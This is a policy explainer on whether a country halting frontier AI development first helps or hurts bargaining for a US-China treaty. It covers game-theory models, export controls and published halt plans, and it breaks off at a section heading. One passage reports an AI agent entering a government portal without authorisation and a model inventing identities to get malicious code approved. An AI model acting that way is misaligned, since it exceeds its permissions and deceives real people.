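# Whether Unilateral AI Restraint Strengthens or Weakens Bargaining for a Treaty

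## What going first means, and where AI treaty talks stand

Unilateral AI restraint is a limit that one country or company puts on its own AI development without a binding promise from its rivals to do the same. Many people who fear advanced AI want a treaty that would bind at least the United States and China to slow or stop work on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. They disagree about whether a country that holds back before any treaty exists makes one more likely or gives up something it could have traded for one.

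Suppose the United States, which leads in AI, orders its companies to stop training stronger models, while Chinese companies carry on. Six months later, the two countries begin negotiating a treaty under which both would stop. On one view, the Americans have little to offer, because China already has the American halt it would have made concessions to get. On another, the halt proves that the Americans take the danger seriously and gives China an existing stop to join, neither of which talk alone could have done. A third view is that the United States should instead have taken one small, announced step and waited for a reply before taking the next.

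Whether going first helps to get a treaty is a separate question from whether to halt AI, or what would be lost by halting. A person can favour a halt and still think that going first is a bad way to get a treaty.

### Kinds of unilateral restraint

The answer may depend on details of the case, such as how much the leader gives up. A halt stops the development of more capable frontier models, while pacing slows the advance of capabilities without stopping it. A country that has only slowed down can still offer to stop, so it keeps something to trade. But pacing is harder to describe, and so harder for a rival to check. Anton Leicht made this point in an interview at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). He noted that the industry has no agreed standard for "paced" development. It could mean a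 ceiling on what models can do, a rule about compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), or a rule about how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones.

Restraint also differs in how easily a country can undo it. A president can lift a presidential order, and the chips will still be in the data centres, but the lost months and the engineers who have moved abroad do not come back. A leading country that can restart at any time can use that as a threat, but the same ability may make its rival doubt that the stop will last.

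Unilateral restraint can also be conditional. If the United States tells China, "We will stop for six months, and start again unless you stop too," the stop is still unilateral, since China has promised nothing, but it works much more like an offer than an unconditional stop does. It can influence China only if China believes both that the Americans will resume if it continues and that they will stay stopped if it joins them.

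The effect of restraint also depends on who does it. A company that stops leaves its domestic competitors free to continue, and it cannot sign a treaty. Leicht argued that if even one major developer broke from an industry consensus on pacing, almost as much risk would remain. He thought the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, write the consensus into law and eventually pursue it internationally. Some argue that the president could instead use antitrust law to block the companies from coordinating.

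A leading state that went first would give up some or all of its lead. A close rival that stopped first would give up its chance of catching up, but it would also weaken the leader's stated reason for racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. That argument would be much weaker if China stopped. A middle power with no frontier models has little to stop, so its restraint could work only by example or by pressure on others.

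### Two models of the race

How a rival responds to a stop depends on which outcome it likes best. Game theorists have two standard models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to continue no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will stop too. (The name comes from hunters who can catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag.) The table ranks the four outcomes for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other side ranks them the same way from its own position.

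| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It goes on, the rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| Both go on | 2 | 2 |
| It stops, the rival goes on | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the order of the two best outcomes, but that is enough to reverse the advice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival continues. So both continue and get 2, though both would prefer to stop and get 3. A treaty could get them both 3 if inspections and penalties removed the gain from cheating.

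If the leader stops first and permanently, the rival continues and gets its best outcome, 4. A treaty under which both stop would lower the rival's payoff to 3, so it has no reason to sign. Before the leader stopped, the same treaty would have raised the rival's payoff from 2 to 3. If the leader can credibly threaten to start again, the rival is back to comparing 3 with 2 and has a reason to sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, the effect of stopping first on the rival's willingness to sign depends almost entirely on whether the leader's stop is reversible and conditional.

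In a stag hunt, each side does best by doing what the other does, so both racing and both stopping are stable outcomes. Doubt about each other keeps the two sides racing. If the payoffs measure how much each side gains, and not just the order of its preferences, a side does better to stop when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop. If being left behind were much worse, say −7 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 90% sure. If the leader visibly stops, its rival no longer has that doubt and does best by stopping too. A treaty would then serve mostly to keep each side reassured. The leader still takes a risk, because it has to move before it knows its rival's preferences for certain. If the United States has stag-hunt preferences and China has prisoner's dilemma preferences, the United States stops, China keeps racing, and the United States gets its worst result.

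Which column fits depends largely on whether a government expects the winner to control superintelligence. If it does, winning alone looks best, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks that nobody could control such a system, winning alone is a disaster too, and the best outcome is for both sides to stop. Public statements from Washington mostly fit the prisoner's dilemma. President Trump, for example, has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such statements are weak evidence of what a government would actually do, and beliefs can change. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, thinks that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown may soften as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

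### How far ahead the United States is

How much a leader gives up by going first depends on the size of its lead. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times China's compute. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing US export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close.

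With a lag of six to nine months, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in that time if they kept their present pace. So in the opening case, the diplomats would meet at about the time the American lead in models ran out.

That arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same pace without new American models to draw on, which is doubtful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They split Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models themselves. The larger the derived part, the more an American stop would slow China as well. Washington could also cut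 off some of those channels without anyone's agreement. Tilmanr and Schaeffer were considering a case where no deal with China is possible and American companies limit their own pace anyway.

Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought put the American advantage in compute at nine to one, somewhat above Wang's figure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that this ratio is the main American advantage and matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI scientists and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if need be, its military. If Parrack is right, a leader that stops training stronger models but keeps its chips, and keeps its rival from getting them, gives up the smaller of its two advantages.

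Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Even if the United States had nine times China's compute, three American companies with equal shares would each have only three times as much as a fully pooled Chinese project.

The chip controls are tightening for now. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American maker Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that China's own chips were probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

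### The calls to slow down, and the talks

Until September 2026, the people calling for a slowdown were mainly outside the AI companies' top ranks. That changed within a few weeks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) traces the shift to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Two incidents had already caused alarm. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, and an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. On the weekend of 12 September, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower frontier development. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued that this would need cooperation between the United States and China. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies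 signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately.

Neither government welcomed the idea. Trump called the fears of catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to hand China the advantage, and Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. Some American commentators were open to a conditional slowdown. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, tied any pause or pacing to reciprocal Chinese restraint.

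Within two weeks of those exchanges, Xi made a state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September. The two governments had little earlier diplomacy on AI to build on. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they held a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended with the change of US administration. Later in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI by mid-2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks.

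The White House published the results of the September visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which has two substantive items. The countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the dialogue to systems beyond human ability. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two items but uses the term "AI".

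Some observers have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but much of it is still undefined. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert.

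Neither item limits what either country may build. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews story, reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Describing the dialogue on 10 November, Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. A second ChinaTechNews story, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

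The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a more general appeal from Xi for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails for AI safety, but neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentioned one.

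As of early December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI development, and neither the United States nor China has offered to stop or slow down first. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have import duties and a tariff truce to settle.

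## The case for restraint only as part of a deal

On 6 December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause on its own. He said he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thought the chances of getting one were "very low" and that it would be especially hard to keep in place for long, but wrote that "we should try".

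On this view, China will accept a limit on both countries only if it expects to do worse by racing. It has reason to expect this as long as the United States is ahead and controls the supply of advanced chips. If the United States halts first, racing looks better to China, and the United States has received nothing in exchange.

Suppose China is roughly eight months behind, which is within the range Dan Wang gave. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimates that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If Beijing believes that, it can race and fall perhaps 18 months behind, or join a mutual halt and stay eight months behind, so the halt is better. But if the United States has already stopped for good, China can race, catch up in about eight months, and then pull ahead. Signing a treaty would then keep China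 in second place and gain it nothing, because the Americans have already stopped. The example assumes that China cares mainly about its place in the race, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and that it does not expect the Americans to start again.

The same logic applies to a Chinese halt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that if Beijing restrained its developers while believing American labs were secretly advancing, it would have strong reason to defect. Even some campaigners for a pause want it to come through a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI as "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign.

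### What Amodei would do before a deal

Amodei would support a halt only if China joined, but he would start slowing down at home. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which need not come strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

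Amodei would not give up the American advantage. He wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In a follow-up essay in November, he summed up this part of the plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

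That November essay still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By December he thought a global pause would be desirable but still doubted it was feasible. He believed it could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, and that would not require a treaty. Democracies would adopt security and export measures that constrain China, and China would limit its own development because advanced AI threatens the Communist Party.

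Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, explains why people who think as Amodei does pair pacing with export controls. If AI that builds its own successors is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China too, and export controls can do that without China's consent.

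### Chips as leverage

Anthropic makes the general case for bargaining from strength in its May paper. It calls a lead over China a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

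There is independent evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, though some of it is old. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent cloud executive who in May 2025 called limited computing resources his "most severe problem". In 2024, the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, said that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. On the current gap, Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

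Advocates of export controls often compare them to weapons in an arms control negotiation, which a country gives up as part of a treaty rather than before asking for one. If Washington gave China equal access to compute before a treaty, China would be in a good position to race and would have little reason to agree to a pause.

This argument is stronger against giving up chip controls early than against halting early. If Parrack is right about compute, a leader that halts but keeps its chip advantage can resume development with most of its bargaining power intact. The comparison with disarmament fits best if the halt is hard to reverse or if the leader also shares its compute.

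Critics of the controls reply that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but little of its trust, which each new control reduces further. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed the controls to obtain a pause. Advocates answer that the controls date from October 2022, so most of the diplomatic damage is done and easing them would not undo it. That seems too strong, because easing the controls might restore some trust, if not all of it. The question is whether that would be worth the lost leverage.

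### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed that the United States "trade throttling for pacing", where throttling means holding back China's AI development. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

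An equal slowdown might not appeal to Beijing. If both countries slow by the same proportion, both are safer, but the country that started ahead stays ahead. An exchange in Mark Beall's May column for Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, suggests this worry. Beall reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

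Without a threat to throttle its AI development, China weighs second place under a deal against a race it might win. With the threat, the alternative to a deal is falling much further behind. The most obvious way to throttle China is through controls on compute, including chip sales, rented computing power and the machines that make chips.

To be believed, such a threat must involve a step Washington has not already taken, though Washington can offer to lift controls already in force. One unused option concerns servicing chipmaking machines. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's own immersion lithography tools, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, are not ready for production. American and allied companies still service equipment in China, which speeds the development of those tools, and Chiu argues that existing US rules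 offer a response.

China must also believe that the throttling will stop, or at least not get worse, if it agrees to pace. If controls tighten whatever China does, it gains little by signing. A throttling-for-pacing trade is therefore in tension with Amodei's plan to maintain chip controls. Under his plan, American frontier development would slow, but China would get no promise of more compute. China could still benefit, since a compute advantage matters less when neither side may use it to train stronger models. But this outcome looks a lot like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

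### Keeping the chips without wanting a deal

Many supporters of chip controls do not want to trade them for a mutual limit. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that America must win the AI race, and presented export controls as a way to preserve its advantages. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warns against choosing to "trade away American leadership".

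Trump, who rejects any pause, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy sees two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models everyone else builds on, and thinks Amodei's plan endangers both.

People whose goal is for the United States to win the AI race recommend much the same chip policy as Amodei, so the difference would show only if China seriously offered a halt that inspectors could check. Amodei has said he would accept a pause of that kind. The others would refuse it because it would stop America from winning too. They see chip controls as a way to win the race rather than something to trade for a deal.

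A third camp would sell China more chips. Rhodium Group writes that its members are betting that Chinese dependence on American compute will become strategic leverage. So far, Washington has mostly traded access for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% Trump first requested. By December, the administration had also approved sales of the more capable H200.

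The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return for chips that China did not even want. Chinese companies do seem to want them. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the impact of getting restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". But the Chinese government has tried to do without American chips to encourage domestic production. Since the government would sign any treaty, its weaker interest in the chips may matter more than the companies' demand. An offer to lift export controls could then win fewer concessions than American negotiators expect.

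### Whether the lead can be traded in time

The deal-only view holds up only if the United States can trade its lead. It cannot give up eight months of progress the way it could scrap a missile, but it can promise not to extend the lead, or it can offer China compute. Compute that helps China catch up also weakens the pressure on China to keep its side of the bargain. Rented access may therefore be a better offer than exported chips, because an American provider can cut off a customer using its data centre but cannot take back a chip already in China.

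The threat behind the bargain also has to be believable. Few in Beijing can doubt that Trump is willing to race, but they have more reason to doubt that he would stop if they signed. A president who shared Amodei's fears would have the opposite problem. His threat to race would be harder to believe, because he would think the resulting system might escape everyone's control and harm his own country too. Throttling avoids much of this difficulty, since Washington can restrict chips without building anything more dangerous. It still has drawbacks, including lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is that the United States commits fully to neither tight controls nor open sales, because of fear of retaliation and shifting influence in the White House.

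Finally, there must be time to bargain before the leverage fades. Rhodium estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The 2030 figures depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese expansion | 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell China remote access to US compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
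| Enforce tight controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Waiting improves the American position if controls are tight and Chinese production is weak. But if Chinese production is strong, the ratio falls by more than half in three years, even if Washington enforces its controls well. Someone who expects strong Chinese production should want to bargain soon, while the threat is near its strongest.

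The danger may leave less time to negotiate than the chips do. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. A treaty that took several years to negotiate would come too late to prevent that. Wagman suggests a smaller agreement, in which the two countries would settle in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI. They would also agree on which development steps each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. They would not have to agree on a permanent limit on the pace of development, though each would still need a way to detect cheating.

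If the odds of a global pause are "very low", a rule of halting only if China does too will most likely mean no halt. The rule could still be right, since halting first could be even less likely to produce a treaty. But its supporters need to show that holding out makes a treaty more likely, not only that halting first would give something away.

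## The case for stopping first, and how halt plans expect others to follow

If the United States will halt only when China does, and China sets the same condition, both will continue even if both would rather stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, wants the United States to break the deadlock by pausing first. Lifland (2026) set out the group's position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. The group argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In the group's view, the United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless.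 Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down too.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time is needed for safety. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead is far shorter than that. The group estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting periods, during which companies could not use a new model for AI research, would delay the main milestones by only a few months. If the United States will eventually need China's cooperation, it makes sense to use the lead to get it.

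### What a halt could achieve before a treaty

A government loses nothing by warning about AI, but if the United States halted, it would lose part of its lead and its companies would lose a great deal of money. A government that privately thought the danger was exaggerated would be unlikely to accept those losses for show. This makes a halt a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by faking it.

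Barnett and Scher (2025) make this argument for AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt because it thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. They write that a domestic American halt would be a "clear and costly signal" and might make an international agreement more likely. But they list the order in which countries should halt as an open research question. They note that it may be more politically viable for the United States to force other countries to stop first, or for everyone to stop at once.

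A halt would also give negotiators some time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but a pause by the leader would hold the frontier roughly still during talks. Without one, negotiators would have to agree on limits for systems that keep getting stronger. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause alone at first if its lead were large enough, but would need China to pause at the same time if the lead were small. They don't specify how many months' lead would be enough.

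Halting first would also show whether a halt can work. Barnett and Scher ask whether a president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so and with what legal powers, and whether the companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would get in the way. A country that halted would learn which activities it had to forbid, how companies tried to evade the rules, and what its courts would allow. Other governments could then copy the rules that worked.

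Finally, a halt is easier to join once it has begun. A Chinese official who wanted to slow down could point to the American halt, and opponents could no longer reply that the Americans were racing. This matters most if some people in Beijing already favour a slowdown but cannot defend it while the United States speeds ahead.

Supporters of a deal-only approach would object that by stopping first, the United States gives China the halt without getting a concession in return. Lifland's proposal partly addresses this objection, because the American pause would last only as long as a deal seemed possible.

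Even a temporary pause could use up most of the American lead. If that lead is eight months, six months of failed talks could cut it to two. Chinese negotiators would know this, and could keep talking while their companies caught up. Before the talks had clearly failed, American officials would have to judge whether China was determined to race, which is hard to do while its government is still negotiating.

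The threat to resume is also rather mild, since Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as possible. China would have more reason to fear the other half of his fallback, the attempt to slow China down. This resembles the throttling that Goldstein and Salib would threaten, but Lifland would pause first and throttle only if talks failed.

### Halting alone or preparing to halt

Most published halt plans propose less than Lifland does and concentrate on first-phase measures, the national laws and controls a country would put in place before or alongside a treaty. Some of these would stop AI development, but many would only make it possible to stop later.

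The plan closest to Lifland's is in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its *Appendixes* (2025) give an example in which the United States moves first. The executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might use more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The request would cover all companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The United States would urge other countries that host AI development to take similar steps, and tell them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

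This halt is conditional. When Aguirre proposed it, no existing model had used as much compute as his limit allowed, so companies would have given up future training runs but none of their current work. That small sacrifice makes the pause easier to adopt but also a weaker signal, since a government that did not believe in the danger could accept it too.

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also proposes that countries act before international institutions exist. Its Phase 0 consists of laws, policies and new institutions that countries "should implement immediately" to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. The international institutions follow in Phase 1. A country that adopted Phase 0 today would restrain itself without a promise from its rivals, although ControlAI wants many countries to adopt it.

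MIRI asks for less at the start in its two documents. Barnett and Scher mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. A government can build its part of the switch without using it or agreeing with MIRI about extinction risk. A first version might work only inside the United States.

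Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, and they too suggest preparatory steps. Governments could start tracking AI chips, develop ways to check what chips are doing, set up hotlines and avoid building secret data centres. They also sketch a staged path to the treaty, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, move on to confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, and only then negotiate limits, with neither country halting alone at any stage.

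The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes Plan A, under which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the American president proposes a joint regime to China and China accepts. The United States does not pause first. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, now wants a pause before the talks, and he names Plan A and the MIRI treaty as examples of the deal those talks might produce. He is therefore adding a step to two plans that were written to work without it.

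Other researchers would start with the middle powers, which cannot win the race and have reason to fear whoever does. These countries would sign an agreement that took effect only when its members represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so no country would have to act alone. Rich countries could not reach the population threshold by themselves, since the European Union and Japan together have well under a tenth of the world's people.

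| Plan | What a country does before a treaty | Why others would join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | Pauses AI research and development | The pause shows that the danger is real to the leader |
| Aguirre | Pauses the largest training runs, and may resume if others refuse | The pause may end, and non-members lose access to chips |
| ControlAI | Passes laws against uncontrollable AI | No country gains from being wiped out |
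| Barnett and Scher | Builds the ability to halt | Agreement about the risk, with rewards and penalties |
| Scher and colleagues | Tracks chips and develops ways to verify a halt | Shared fear, benefits for members, and sanctions |
| Plan A | Proposes a joint regime | China shares the fear and would prefer a tie to losing |
| Middle-power coalition | Signs, then waits for enough others | Growing trade penalties for staying out |

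### Example and shared tools

A country that halts unconditionally relies heavily on its example to persuade others, since it no longer offers them anything in return for halting. Aguirre does not expect example to be enough. In *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), a chapter of the same essay, he writes that race dynamics make it very difficult for anyone to stop unilaterally, and that at least the United States and China must "independently decide" not to build superintelligence. A treaty would then assure each that the other was keeping to that decision.

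Aguirre points out that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible. States decided against it without being forced to. He adds that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. Superhuman AI offers far more wealth and power than cloned soldiers, so governments will find it harder to leave alone. The comparison also gives little support to going first, because it shows that states can separately decide against a technology, not that one state can persuade another by stopping.

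ControlAI seeks these decisions country by country. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group describes writing policy briefs for particular countries and draft bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. If many legislatures passed such laws at about the same time, no country would have to act long before the others. But this kind of campaign depends on citizens and lawmakers who can pressure their government to change course, and they have much less room to do that in China.

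ControlAI's two-phase plan also leaves the hard problem of getting rival states to accept restraint in the first place. According to the summary of *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0 aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. No single country's law could do this, so every country able to build superintelligence would have to adopt the measures or face some other obstacle. Phase 1 is supposed to keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, but that would help preserve restraint only after the rivals had accepted it.

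It is clearer how shared verification tools could draw countries in. A government that would like to stop but expects its rival to cheat can join once it can check what the rival is doing. Under Aguirre's plan, American rules on AI hardware would come first, and countries that later signed the treaty would have to impose requirements at least as strong. Chips that already reported their computing to the American authorities could then also report to an international agency. Several governments could share control of a chip's licence, so that the chip would run only with permission from enough of them. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach to disclosures, in which the United States and China would agree on a reporting format and other countries could join by filling in the same forms.

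Plan A goes furthest in trying to make trust unnecessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that joint audits could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If those estimates are right, each country could sign even if it expected the other to cheat as much as possible.

These tools make a treaty safer for a country that already wants one, but they do not persuade the others. They may also take too long to develop for anyone who plans to halt first. Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, while Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months. The United States could rely on human inspectors at first, or it could develop the tools before it paused. If it developed them first, it could follow Barnett and Scher's advice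 to build the Off Switch early, which requires no halt and gives up none of the lead.

### Chips, markets and pressure

Several plans would reward members and shut out everyone else. Under Aguirre's treaty, members would get technical help managing their AI systems, while export controls would limit non-members' access to advanced hardware. He thinks the controls are practical because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A would give other countries data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce.

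Such rewards could work well on a country without its own chip industry, but they are less likely to move China, which already faces export controls and is building its own supply. Both MIRI and the AI Futures Project deal with this by starting from an American-Chinese agreement and using chips and benefits to attract everyone else. Astral Codex Ten calls the benefits for other countries not strictly necessary, since those countries could do little with AI on their own. MIRI also argues that an agreement could succeed without worldwide adoption if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is a way for a strong coalition to deal with holdouts, but not a reason for China to join the United States in forming one.

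The same difficulty affects pressure. Scher and colleagues want members to respond to dangerous projects with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort with sabotage or military strikes. These measures could apply both to countries that never joined and to those that left. They argue for such pressure in some detail and cite precedents. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. But as they acknowledge, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Iran and North Korea are also far weaker than the countries that put pressure on them, and nobody could treat the United States or China the same way without enormous risk.

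The middle-power plan is meant to pressure the superpowers anyway. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's AI research became more dangerous, members would escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. They would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. As the coalition grew, so would the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join to gain an advantage over the other, leaving its rival isolated.

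This mechanism is more detailed than most, but it has a serious weakness. The United States could threaten or reward members one at a time, and the early ones would have the most to gain by leaving. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would make governments warier of signing. The plan's designers accept that timing also matters, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might tolerate almost any temporary economic loss to get there. An American halt would make the coalition's job much easier, because its members would have only one superpower left to press and could expect Washington's help.

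### Fear of the same danger

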